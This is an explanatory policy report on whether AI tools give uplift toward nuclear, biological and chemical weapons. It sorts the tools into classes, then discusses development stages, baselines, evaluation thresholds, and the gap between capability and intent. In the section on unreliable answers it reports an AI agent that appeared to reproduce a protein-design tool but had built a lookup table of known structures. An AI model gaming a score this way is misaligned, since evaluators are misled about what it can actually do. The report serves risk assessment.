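# Assessing how AI tools could contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction

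## The problem facing nonproliferation officials

Nonproliferation means keeping nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from spreading to new states, groups and people. Diplomats negotiate treaties, inspectors visit plants and count material, and licensing officers refuse certain exports. Since about 2022, all of them have also had to consider how artificial intelligence (AI) affects proliferation.

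The risk that AI could help spread weapons of mass destruction now comes up at the highest level. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told a UN Security Council meeting that people might misuse AI to develop biological weapons and proposed that states agree to prohibit this, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). In December, Blaise Metreweli, head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned that AI could speed up the development of chemical weapons, according to Corbett's *MI6 tracking 'potentially catastrophic risks' linked to AI* (2026).

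That question is too broad to answer, though. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka 2025), a study for diplomats funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, points out that "AI" covers everything from weather-prediction systems to chatbots that write computer code. "Proliferation" covers both a government that spends twenty years on an enrichment plant and a handful of people in a rented room. A tool that saves the government six months may be useless to the smaller group.

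Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Officials often add radiological devices, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and use the abbreviation CBRN for all four. Proliferation is the spread of these weapons, or of the means to make them, to new states, groups or people. Most of the difficulty comes from the means, because so many of them are dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and weapons uses.

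### The development pathway

A weapons effort passes through five stages, which together make up the development pathway. Bajema and Zarka define them in roughly these terms:

- Research and development takes enough science to know how the weapon works and to turn that knowledge into a process.
- Acquisition means getting the source materials, the specialised equipment and somewhere to use them.
- Production means making the material in quantity, well beyond a laboratory sample.
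- Weaponisation means turning that material into a device that works.
- Delivery takes a reliable way of getting the weapon to its target.

An actor has to complete all five stages. Help could make a large difference at the stage where the effort would otherwise have failed, but even impressive-looking help changes little at a stage the actor could have completed without it. Each stage also requires different people and skills, so competence at one does not carry over to the next.

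### What stands in the way

Materials are the oldest barrier and, for nuclear weapons, still the highest. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and making either takes large industrial facilities. Bajema and Zarka call this the fundamental challenge of a nuclear programme and note that no AI system can produce the material. Chemical weapons need precursor chemicals, many of which have ordinary industrial uses. Biological agents can multiply, so the starting quantity matters less, and controls focus on access to dangerous strains.

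Suspicious equipment orders are easier to spot in some fields than in others. The civilian nuclear market is small and closely regulated, so an unusual order stands out. Biotechnology is a fast-growing commercial sector with many startups and service providers, and university departments and drug companies also have much of the equipment a weapons programme would want. Most orders for this equipment come from legitimate customers, so a seller will usually have little reason to suspect any one of them.

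Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation*, Bajema (2024) describes it as know-how that nobody can get from reading. It includes dexterity, a feel for when a procedure is going wrong, and the ability to improvise when it does. People argue about this barrier more than any other in connection with AI, because a chatbot that helps with troubleshooting might supply some tacit knowledge, and because nobody can measure it directly, as they can a quantity of uranium.

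A weapons project also needs somebody to recruit specialists from several fields, pay them, get them to cooperate and keep the work going through failures. Even well-resourced states can struggle with this. Bajema and Zarka mention bureaucratic inertia and poor coordination between departments, and add that AI experts and weapons scientists rarely work in the same team or even the same institution. A small group may not have the specialists at all.

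The need for secrecy makes the other barriers harder to overcome. A covert programme cannot advertise for staff or call the manufacturer when a machine breaks down, and a laboratory accident may expose it. Unlike the other barriers, this one exists largely because governments and international bodies employ inspectors, customs officers and intelligence services.

### The institutions that rely on these barriers

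The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, depends on nuclear material being scarce. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise to pursue disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and accounting to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Officials call these checks IAEA safeguards. AI companies also use the word "safeguards", but for measures meant to stop people from misusing a model.

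The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectorate, so it relies on national laboratory rules and, less reassuringly, on the difficulty of making such weapons. If AI reduced that difficulty, there would be no international inspectors to notice.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW also oversaw the destruction of the stockpiles that member states had declared. Future of Life Institute's *Chemical Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* records that the United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023. Both this convention and the Biological Weapons Convention contain a "general purpose criterion". Meier (2024), writing for a German Foreign Office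 conference on AI and WMD, explains that it bans every chemical and biological agent that serves no peaceful purpose, whether or not AI had a part in it. A newly invented poison designed by a computer is therefore already illegal, but it is harder to detect because much of the OPCW's routine inspection work starts from lists of named chemicals. Meier also quotes a warning from the OPCW's Director-General that AI could make it quick and easy to find new ways to make known toxic compounds.

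Export control groups are informal associations of supplier states. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological ones, and the Missile Technology Control Regime covers means of delivery. Members agree on lists of sensitive items, and each then licenses its own exporters. This system suits physical goods, but Meier argues that it is poorly suited to AI, which is intangible and spreads easily.

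Treaties bind only the states that join them, so they do not bind terrorist groups. The Security Council tried to close that gap in 2004 with resolution 1540, which requires every state to refuse support to non-state actors seeking WMD, outlaw their attempts, and control the relevant materials at home. How well this works depends on each state's ability to police its own territory.

Most nonproliferation controls are designed to track physical things, and they handle knowledge less well. Governments classify nuclear weapon designs, and some export rules cover technical data, but much of the underlying science is available in libraries and on the internet. Officials could accept that as long as using it took years of training. A technology that helps untrained people use that science presents a harder problem than a better centrifuge would, because officials at least know how to look for centrifuges.

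### Four terms

AI is a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, spreads through most of an economy and changes many activities at once. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, presents this as sceptics' main argument against arms control for AI, on the grounds that a technology developed in civilian life is exceptionally hard to control. AI's wide use also makes assessment harder. An analyst can learn something from a missile part in a suspicious shipment, because missiles have few uses, but almost nothing from the fact that a suspicious laboratory uses AI, because innocent laboratories use it too.

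The baseline is what the same actor could achieve without the AI tool, using textbooks, search engines, colleagues and money. Uplift is the gain in capability over that baseline. If a chatbot correctly answers a dangerous question, but the actor could have found the answer in a public library that afternoon, the uplift is close to zero. The baseline also changes over time. Bajema describes search engines that already include generative AI, so "without AI" needs to be defined.

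Much of the literature uses "uplift" more narrowly, to mean what a novice gains. "Raising the ceiling" means extending what already skilled or well-funded actors can do. A chatbot that explains standard laboratory practice might give a beginner uplift without raising the ceiling, while a specialised tool for designing molecules could easily do the reverse.

### How the question reached officials

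In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US State Department asked its International Security Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, to study what AI and related technologies would mean for arms control and nonproliferation. The board's report came out in November 2023. According to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster*, the board saw AI in the nuclear field largely as an aid to detecting early signs of a hidden programme. It was more pessimistic about other weapons, judging that AI "is likely to lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons development", partly by reducing the research needed to find candidate weapons. But the board found no consensus within the US government on how to approach the risks where AI meets biotechnology, and it called those risks and their timing uncertain, so an official could cite the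 report in support of either urgent action or more study.

In July 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments from leading AI companies to test their models for biological, chemical and radiological risks. That October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which Bajema summarises. Among other things, Biden directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to evaluate whether AI could help people develop or produce CBRN weapons, and how it could help counter them.

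The resulting report reached the White House in April 2024 and the public in June. Homeland Security concluded that AI lowers the barrier to experiments in designing new molecules, which raises the risk of chemical and biological attacks. According to Axios' *DHS* (2024), it also found that some chemical and biological models at the time failed often and made things up. In GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office responsible, gave three reasons for the report's focus on those two weapon types: AI-assisted innovation was further along there, some models already contained chemical and biological formulas, and the Department of Energy was writing a separate, classified report on nuclear and radiological threats. Partly because of this division of labour between the two departments, the public reports contain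 far more about chemical and biological weapons than about nuclear and radiological ones.

Germany held a conference on AI and WMD in Berlin in June 2024. In July, the UN Secretary-General's report for disarmament officials, *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2024), covered AI alongside biology and chemistry.

By then diplomats had heard many warnings but knew little about the technology. Bajema wrote her primer for them at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, which published it in December 2024. She said the risk was hard to assess because there were many models, their abilities varied and the technology was changing quickly. Many models had advanced in the few months she spent writing. She thought early assessments of the WMD risk from generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce new text or images) were overblown,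 because developers had trained most models to refuse harmful requests, a malicious user could not trust a model's answers without asking an expert, and models could not supply tacit knowledge. Her judgment applied to the models of 2024, and she thought all three obstacles might weaken. She wanted governments to set benchmarks and keep re-testing models.

### Two readings

Officials who ask for advice today tend to hear one of two things. The first is that AI removes the knowledge barrier. Meier claims, with little qualification, that AI can help people who now lack the knowledge to produce fissile materials or toxic substances acquire WMD capabilities. The argument is strongest for biological and chemical weapons, where much of the equipment is already in commercial use and the need for expertise has been a major barrier. If a patient, cheap and knowledgeable assistant can replace that expertise,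 more people could attempt an attack, and even a very rare wish to do so becomes more dangerous. Companies train their models to refuse such requests, but Meier does not expect those limits to hold.

The second is that AI speeds up those who are already capable and does little for anyone else. Bajema and Zarka spent a year surveying and interviewing specialists, most of them from the United States and allied countries. Between 17 and 53 people answered a typical question, depending on the weapon. The respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". States can assemble the private data, computing power and staff that make these tools useful, and they have laboratories to test the results. Many of the experts doubted that an actor who needs AI to answer basic technical questions could do much with the answers. On this view, most of the threat comes from actors that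 governments already worry about.

The two sides disagree about how much of the difficulty of making these weapons was ever a lack of knowledge that AI could supply. Callahan accepted much of both positions. She told GZERO Media that AI would lower barriers "for all actors, including malign actors", but said in the same interview that she had become more sanguine after studying the subject, because "the physical creation of these threats remains hard".

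## Sorting the AI tools by what they do and who can use them

People disagree between those two readings partly because they are picturing different tools. One person is thinking of a novice with a chatbot, another of a government training its own model on secret test data, and both call it "AI". Bajema and Zarka advise officials to ask which type of tool, trained on which data, is supposed to produce which result.

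Bajema and Zarka divide AI tools into predictive AI, which finds patterns in existing data to forecast, classify or optimise, and generative AI, which produces new content. This is a good start, but it groups chatbots with protein-design programs, even though the two have different training data and users. The seven classes below divide the tools more finely, though they overlap a little and many real systems combine several.

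Nearly all these tools use machine learning, in which the computer derives rules from example data instead of relying on a person who understands the problem to write them. It produces an output, measures the error and adjusts a large set of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to reduce it. Bajema points out that an average algorithm with good data can beat a superior one without it, so an assessor judging whether a tool would work for a weapons task should look for the data before looking at the software.

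### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model is an AI trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. The best known are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Developers first train these models to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands or more specialised chips. They then train them further using human ratings of their answers and problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and code. Many recent models also work through a problem in written steps before answering.

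Building a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Using one costs little or nothing. The user asks a question and gets back an explanation, a summary, a plan or computer code. Most people use these systems through a company's website or app, where the company can refuse requests and close accounts. But anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it outside the developer's control. Open-weight models lag somewhat behind the best closed ones, but users can remove their safeguards more easily and nobody monitors what users ask.

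All five stages of the development pathway involve reading, writing and planning, so general-purpose models are of some use in each. They are most useful in research and development and in acquisition, where much of the work is finding and organising information. They help less where the necessary information is classified or nobody ever wrote it down. They also sometimes "hallucinate", or produce false statements that look just like true ones.

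### AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and little supervision. The model is usually a general-purpose one, and developers add software, called scaffolding, that lets it run code, browse the web, open files and keep notes. The user states a goal. The model writes out the next step and issues a command, the scaffolding executes the command and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose the next step. This loop continues until the task is finished or the time or money runs out.

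When Bajema described agents in late 2024, most of the software for building them required some programming, and she expected their main effects to come later. Companies now sell agents ready-made. The usual measure of their ability is the "50% time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is how long a human needs for software tasks that an AI completes half the time (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November (2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

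The measure covers software tasks and allows for failure half the time, so it doesn't show that an agent can replace a weapons scientist for a week. Fithian recalculated it for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to compare the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time with estimates extrapolated from METR's measure. He finds the estimates 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, though he still calls the real-world abilities impressive.

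Agents' ability to operate other tools may be their most important feature for proliferation. *ToolUniverse* (2025), a platform that connects agents to scientific software and databases, offered 2,777 tools in July 2026, of which 156 dealt with chemistry and small molecules. Somebody who could not install or run a specialist program can now ask an agent for the result in plain language. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes CRISPR-GPT, a multi-agent system that helped junior researchers plan gene-editing experiments and carry them out successfully. The paper adds that scaffolding can raise a system's abilities above those of the bare model, so testing only the bare model may underestimate what a user can do with the full system.

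### Predictive models

A predictive model is a specialised model that forecasts, classifies or optimises within one domain, using data from that domain. Its developers usually train it on labelled examples, such as thousands of compounds with their measured toxicity. Given a new compound, such a model estimates its toxicity and the probability that the estimate is right. Other predictive models forecast the weather, detect unusual payments or warn that a pump is about to fail.

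These models are narrow. Bajema stresses that if the question changes, developers have to start again with a new dataset. Companies and governments have used these models for more than a decade, which makes them the least novel tools in the list and probably the ones that attract the least attention. Many belong to the companies that hold the data, and commercial versions can be expensive. Bajema expects them to affect weapons programmes first in research and development, production and delivery, because those stages generate the most data or already use the most automation.

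### Scientific design models

A scientific design model proposes new molecules, proteins, genetic sequences or components. It learns which combinations occur together in a large collection of known examples, then generates new ones, often to meet a requirement the user sets. Evo 2, for instance, learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA. Chan and colleagues also describe ESM3, which generated a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known one.

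Many of these tools are openly available. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of those 57, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Of the tools the survey classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. That percentage has appeared in several policy documents, but it covers very few tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, apparently citing the same survey, puts the dangerous share at 23% of the leading tools, which would be 13 of the 57, with 8 of them fully open-source. The survey found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it, so developers were not systematically restricting the riskier ones. Some do restrict access. Google DeepMind, for example, makes its protein-design tool AlphaProteo available only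 to selected researchers. In a separate survey, also cited in the Safety Report, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

These models belong almost entirely to research and development. They output designs as computer files, and many of the designs fail when someone makes and tests them. A user therefore needs a laboratory and the skill to interpret disappointing results, both of which a novice lacks.

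### Simulation and process-control models

A simulation model predicts how a physical system will behave, so that engineers can test changes on a computer before building anything. Traditional simulations calculate this behaviour from equations, while AI versions learn it from earlier simulations or test records and can give approximate answers much faster. A process-control model uses sensor readings from a working plant to find better settings or detect faults early.

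Both kinds need data that few people have. Weapons test records are secret, and a plant's sensor records generally stay with its owner. Ordinary industrial versions are on sale, but a buyer without a plant has nothing to connect them to. Both kinds are therefore mainly useful to states with existing programmes, chiefly in production, with some use in research and development and weaponisation. Bajema and Zarka also warn that a design that works in simulation can fail in reality, because materials vary and equipment has tolerances that the model leaves out.

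### AI joined to physical equipment

This class includes robots, 3D printers and automated laboratories, some of which customers can use remotely. The AI turns a goal into machine instructions, and the equipment carries them out. Sensors or cameras may then send back results for the next round.

Researchers have already built AI systems that run laboratory equipment. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, in which AI agents control a two-armed robot that grows cells about as well as people do by hand. Another system, Coscientist, used the language model GPT-4 to plan and run chemical reactions on automated equipment. In both cases, though, skilled researchers had assembled the equipment and chosen a task that suited it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, listed useful robotic work such as housework among the things general-purpose AI could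 not do.

Well-funded laboratories can buy the equipment, and other customers can rent time on it remotely, subject to the provider's checks. Cheap 3D printers are common, but they cannot make most of the specialised parts a weapons programme would need. The equipment matters mainly for production and less for weaponisation. People still have to supply the materials, maintain the machines and deal with problems the instructions do not cover.

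### Tools that generate text, images, voice and video

Many image and video generators are diffusion models. Developers add random noise to pictures and train the model to remove it. The trained model can start from pure noise and produce a picture that matches a written description. Similar tools imitate voices. All of these tools learn from public material and are cheap or free, and users need only provide a prompt or a short sample.

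Tools that generate text and video are only indirectly connected with weapons. Somebody could use them to pose as a legitimate customer when buying from a supplier, or to spread false reports around an attack. The experts Bajema and Zarka consulted put disinformation and operational planning among the most immediate risks for every weapon type. However, a forged video does not help anyone produce nuclear material or a disease agent, and a careful supplier can check a customer's identity without relying on how convincing an email sounds.

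### Four levels of adaptation

The same model can function as a different tool depending on how far the user has adapted it. Bajema describes a series of adaptation methods, each requiring more money, data and skill than the one before.

Off-the-shelf use is the lowest level. The user types a request, perhaps with a few worked examples or a list of steps, and doesn't modify the model. This takes no data and little skill, although people who know the subject ask better questions.

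With retrieval, the user supplies documents, and the software finds the relevant passages and adds them to the question. The model can then draw on material missing from its training without being changed. Retrieval was already easy for small collections in 2024, when Google's NotebookLM accepted 50 sources of up to 500,000 words each. Larger or mixed collections usually needed a programmer. A state with decades of technical reports in its archives could gain a lot from retrieval, but a group with only public documents would gain much less because the model has probably already learned from many of them.

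Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. It requires curated examples, some computing power and people who can tell whether the model has improved. One method, distillation, trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used this method to fine-tune a large model for about $10,000, far less than the cost of pre-training it.

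Custom training means building a model from scratch. Bajema and Zarka expect only advanced states to manage this for weapons work, and expect non-state actors and poorer states to rely on public generative models and commercial predictive ones. They are clearly right about the cost of a leading general-purpose model, but newer evidence suggests their view is too reassuring for small specialised models.

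*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could rebuild published biological design tools. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave each agent 12 hours on one graphics processor, the training data, and either a short abstract or the full paper. Without internet access, the agents wrote the code, trained a model, measured its performance and revised it.

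On the simplest tool, a closed-source program for designing molecules, all four agents roughly matched the original on the one measure the researchers scored. On ProteinMPNN, which designs a protein sequence to fit a given shape, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% of the original's score when given the paper, and the open-weight model Kimi K3 averaged 92%. No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3. The average cost per attempt ranged from about $13 to $31. For comparison, dozens of academics worked on OpenFold, an earlier project to retrain the protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 from scratch.

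This result has three limits. The researchers scored only selected functions, so an agent could beat the original on one score without building a better tool. Some agents may also have remembered ProteinMPNN from their training, since an automated check found signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts. Finally, the researchers gave the agents the data, and this limit matters most for an assessor. Agents have made programming and machine-learning expertise much easier to obtain, at least for smaller tools, but they have not supplied the weapons data. When an actor is said to be training its own model, the assessor should now worry less about whether it has enough programmers and more about what data it has to train on.

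### How a digital tool produces a physical effect

AI works on information, and weapons are physical objects. Bajema and Zarka describe three ways in which a tool can cross the gap.

The first is to turn part of the domain into data. Biologists have done this with genomes, which they can now store, compare and edit as files. A model can then learn from the data, but current AI has nothing to learn from if nobody has recorded the information or its owner keeps it secret.

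The amount of data available to train AI tools varies widely by weapon type and stage of development. Secrecy keeps nuclear weapon designs out of reach, while chemical data is comparatively easy to find. In biology, companies hold a growing share of the data, and some public databases are losing their funding. Less data exists for the later stages of development than for the earlier ones. For example, turning a biological agent into a working weapon has almost no peaceful equivalent, so civilian science has produced little data on it. An established state programme could fill some of these gaps with its own test records, which is one reason the same software may be more useful to it than to a newcomer.

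The second way is to automate manual work. A machine takes over a technician's task, and AI then improves how the machine runs. A programme could then need fewer skilled people. However, the experts in Bajema and Zarka's study noted that automation also creates new kinds of tacit knowledge, because somebody has to learn to work with the machines.

The third is the bridge, Bajema and Zarka's term for a technology that is digital from the start and acts directly on the physical world. Their examples include drones, 3D printers and machines that make DNA. These machines turn a file or a set of instructions into an object or an action, so a better file leads fairly directly to a better result. Bridges also give governments something physical to watch. Chan and colleagues treat DNA synthesis as a critical control point because every digital design has to go through it to become biological material.

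If an assessor cannot say which of these routes would produce a claimed effect, the claim is probably about information alone. Such information may still matter, but mainly at the research stage.

### Systems that both predict and generate

Bajema and Zarka acknowledged in 2025 that the line between predictive and generative AI was blurring. Their example was AlphaFold 3, which uses generative methods to predict protein structures. By late 2026, the more important mixing happens between models. An agent built on a chatbot can use a design model to generate a hundred candidates, a predictive model to rank them, and an automated laboratory to test the best. The measurements then improve the next round. Chan and colleagues describe protein engineering systems that already run much of this cycle.

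An assessor who rates each tool separately could underestimate or overestimate the risk. The tools may do more together than any of them does alone, or the errors of one may spoil the work of the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that most evaluations still look at individual tools, and that it is unclear whether this makes the risk look too large or too small.

Access has to be checked for each tool, because the split between predictive and generative tools no longer indicates who can use them. Bajema and Zarka associated predictive tools with private data and high prices, and generative tools with free public websites, but many specialised biological tools are free to download and some of the strongest design models are restricted.

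The distinction is still useful for judging a particular output. Developers can test a model's predictions against known cases kept out of the training data to measure how often it is wrong on similar cases. A newly generated design has no known answer to check it against. A predictive model can help rank it, but someone has to make and test it to find out whether it works.

### Unreliable answers in late 2026

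In 2025 Bajema and Zarka repeated Bajema's earlier warning that users without expertise cannot rely on a model's answers. Models hallucinate less often now than they did then, and an agent can look up a source, run a calculation or test its own code before answering. An ordinary user now gets more correct answers and has less checking to do.

AI models have improved most at tasks where a computer can check the work, because developers can train them on millions of marked attempts. Their judgement has improved less. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful. Much of a weapons effort is hard for a computer to check, because only a physical test can establish whether a material is pure enough or a device works, and such tests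 are slow, expensive and often dangerous.

Even a computer check can mislead. In the experiment by Muthupandiyan and colleagues, the agent GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to match RFdiffusion3, averaging about 100% of its scores. But when the researchers looked at the proteins, between 86% and 98% were nearly identical to known ones. The agent had built a lookup table of existing structures instead of a model that designs new ones. Specialists caught this because they knew what a real design tool should produce, but a user who could read only the score would have thought the agent had succeeded.

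The argument about unreliable answers has therefore weakened for digital work and for users who can recognise a bad result, but it remains strong for novices attempting physical work. Assessors should no longer apply it equally to all tools and actors.

The table sets out the seven classes by access, data and the stages where each matters most.

| Tool | Who can obtain it | Data it needs | Main pathway stages |
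|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Almost anyone, through a website or as an open-weight download | None from the user; documents or examples if adapted | All five, mostly research and development and acquisition |
| AI agents | Almost anyone, at a higher running cost | A stated goal, plus access to files and software tools | Digital work at any stage, mostly research and development |
| Predictive models | Owners of the data and paying customers; some are free | Large, relevant and usually labelled datasets from one domain | Research and development, production, delivery |
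| Scientific design models | Anyone for many biological tools; selected researchers for some | Large collections of known molecules, proteins or sequences | Research and development |
| Simulation and process-control models | Industrial customers; for weapons work, mainly states with programmes | Test records or sensor readings from a working plant | Production, with some research and development and weaponisation |
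| AI joined to physical equipment | Well-funded laboratories, and remote customers who pass a provider's checks | Digital designs, machine instructions and measured results | Production, with some weaponisation |
| Text, image, voice and video generators | Almost anyone | A prompt or a short sample | Acquisition, and disinformation around delivery |

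## Stating a use-case that can be assessed

The claim that "AI could help a country build nuclear weapons" is too vague to check, because it would be true even if a chatbot only saved one engineer an afternoon's work, and no finding could make it false. To act on such a claim, an official needs to know who would use which tool for which task, and how well they would manage without it.

Bajema ends her primer with a worksheet meant to get diplomats thinking this way. She defines a use-case as a specific scenario in which a tool serves a particular goal. The worksheet lists ten kinds of predictive tool and six kinds of generative tool, with blank boxes for what malicious actors and policymakers might each do with them. That works well for brainstorming, but someone who writes "predict equipment failures" next to "forecasting models" still hasn't specified whose equipment, or whether the owner's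 engineers could already predict the failures.

### The use-case record

A claim becomes testable once the assessor has written down eight things:

- Actor and aim: who is seeking the weapon, and what they want it for.
- Weapon type: nuclear, biological or chemical, and whether the weapon is a known one or a new one.
- Stage: where on the development pathway the tool would help.
- Tool and level of adaptation: the class of AI tool, and whether the actor uses it off the shelf, adds documents, fine-tunes it or trains its own.
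- Data: what the tool needs to learn from or look up, and whether this actor has it.
- Baseline: what the same actor could do without the tool.
- Remaining barriers: what would still stop the actor if the tool worked perfectly.
- Visible traces: what an inspector, a supplier, an intelligence service or an AI company might notice.

The assessor should then add a sentence on what result would prove the claim wrong, preferably with a date. For example, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may happen.

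*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that assessments of AI misuse routinely leave the assumed attacker implicit or describe it inconsistently. It proposes recording six of the attacker's attributes before testing starts: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. Assessors then cannot pick a weaker or stronger attacker after seeing the results. Medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial for the same reason.

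AI companies' thresholds concern different actors. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns help for novices who want to create known biological or chemical threats. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns help for actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", with potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. A model could cross one of these thresholds and not the other, so readers can learn little from a company's statement that its model is "below the threshold" unless they know which actor the company had in mind.

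A use-case also needs to specify which stages of an attack it covers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which non-experts played attackers, using personas based on real cases. The study's list of steps for chemical and biological attacks included production and weaponisation. Its nuclear list left out both and covered obtaining material, transporting it and crossing a border. That is reasonable for a smuggling scenario, but a headline about "nuclear uplift" from such a study would not be evidence of whether AI helps anyone build a bomb.

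The tool entry should name the whole system the actor would use, such as an agent connected to specialist software, not just the chatbot inside it. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, cites evaluations in which agents could already choose among biological tools and begin to operate them.

The choice of baseline can decide the result. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT, which measures how far AI as a whole has changed the danger. Another assessor might compare a new model with the open-weight models that anyone can download today. That comparison measures whether one more release makes things worse, and it will usually give a smaller number. An assessor who only uses today's baseline can miss a slow build-up, because ten releases in a row could each be judged to give "no significant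 uplift" and together add a lot.

### Would AI be worth the trouble?

A completed record shows how a tool could help, but not that the actor would choose to use it. Bajema and Zarka think this point is usually missing from the debate, and suggest asking what a sensible programme manager would ask before spending money on AI.

Assessors need to establish whether the problem still needs solving. Governments worked out many of the scientific and engineering problems of these weapons decades ago, and the old solutions still work. If the real obstacle is a rare material or a specialised building, better software may make no difference. Where a gap does exist, AI has to improve on the old method, not just complicate it. The actor also has to weigh any gain in speed, secrecy, novelty or weapon effectiveness against the effort and the chance that the new method fails. The experts whom Bajema and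 Zarka interviewed often complained that risk analysts credit bad actors with above-average inventiveness, when most non-state actors and many states have stuck to methods they knew.

These questions rule out many uses of custom AI, but far fewer uses of everyday AI. Asking a public model a question takes almost no effort or money, so an actor may try it even when expecting little in return. The main risk is exposure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the company banning accounts and sharing intelligence with authorities. An actor who runs an open-weight model privately avoids that risk.

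The reasoning also assumes that actors weigh costs and benefits, which governments haven't always done. In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, Cross and Carus (2025) found that influential scientists had pressed for some past state biological programmes with only vague ideas of how the weapons would be useful, and that some programmes looked for a military purpose after they had started. A poor return therefore makes a use-case less likely but doesn't rule it out.

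### Capability and intent

Bajema and Zarka argue that writing on AI and biological weapons tends to blur capability, which is what an actor can do, with intent, which is what the actor chooses to do. A test showing that a model can explain laboratory techniques is evidence about capability, but it leads readers to expect attacks. In their view, this exaggerates the biological threat and draws attention away from nuclear and chemical weapons. Few actors have ever had both the means and the wish to use WMD. Information about biological harm has become easier to find over the past thirty years, yet few non-state actors have gone from interest to action. Conventional weapons are usually much easier to obtain and control.

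History supports this argument. Cross and Carus count only about two dozen countries with organised biological weapons programmes since the start of the twentieth century, and no more than ten at once, a peak reached in the late 1970s. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon. The number of programmes has fallen since the 1970s, even though biology has advanced enormously. Cross and Carus attribute this mainly to the weapons' lack of military usefulness, which better software doesn't obviously change. Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that hypothetical AI-enabled bioweapons dominate the headlines while Russia is using a real chemical weapon, chloropicrin, in Ukraine.

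But the number of capable attackers can grow even if the number of people who want to attack doesn't. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes an argument by the AI-risk writer Holden Karnofsky that few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one, and that AI could give would-be attackers the skills they lack. If 10,000 people want to carry out an attack and one in 10,000 of them is able to, there is one capable attacker. If AI raises the share to one in 1,000, there are ten. The numbers are invented, but they show why rare intent is not very reassuring when a tool has many users.

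The number of past attempts can't show how many people want to attack, because those who know they would fail may give up early or never try. Thirty years of easier access to information without a rush of attempts suggests that few want to. But that record may not predict the effect of AI models, which can answer follow-up questions, unlike a library.

Capability can also change intent, as Cross and Carus acknowledge. Even a mistaken belief about capability may change it. Nathan Paxton suggests in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) that Chinese leaders might revise their judgement of American intentions on biological weapons if the United States pursues superior AI without proper safeguards. Each side could then mistake the other's precautions for weapons preparations.

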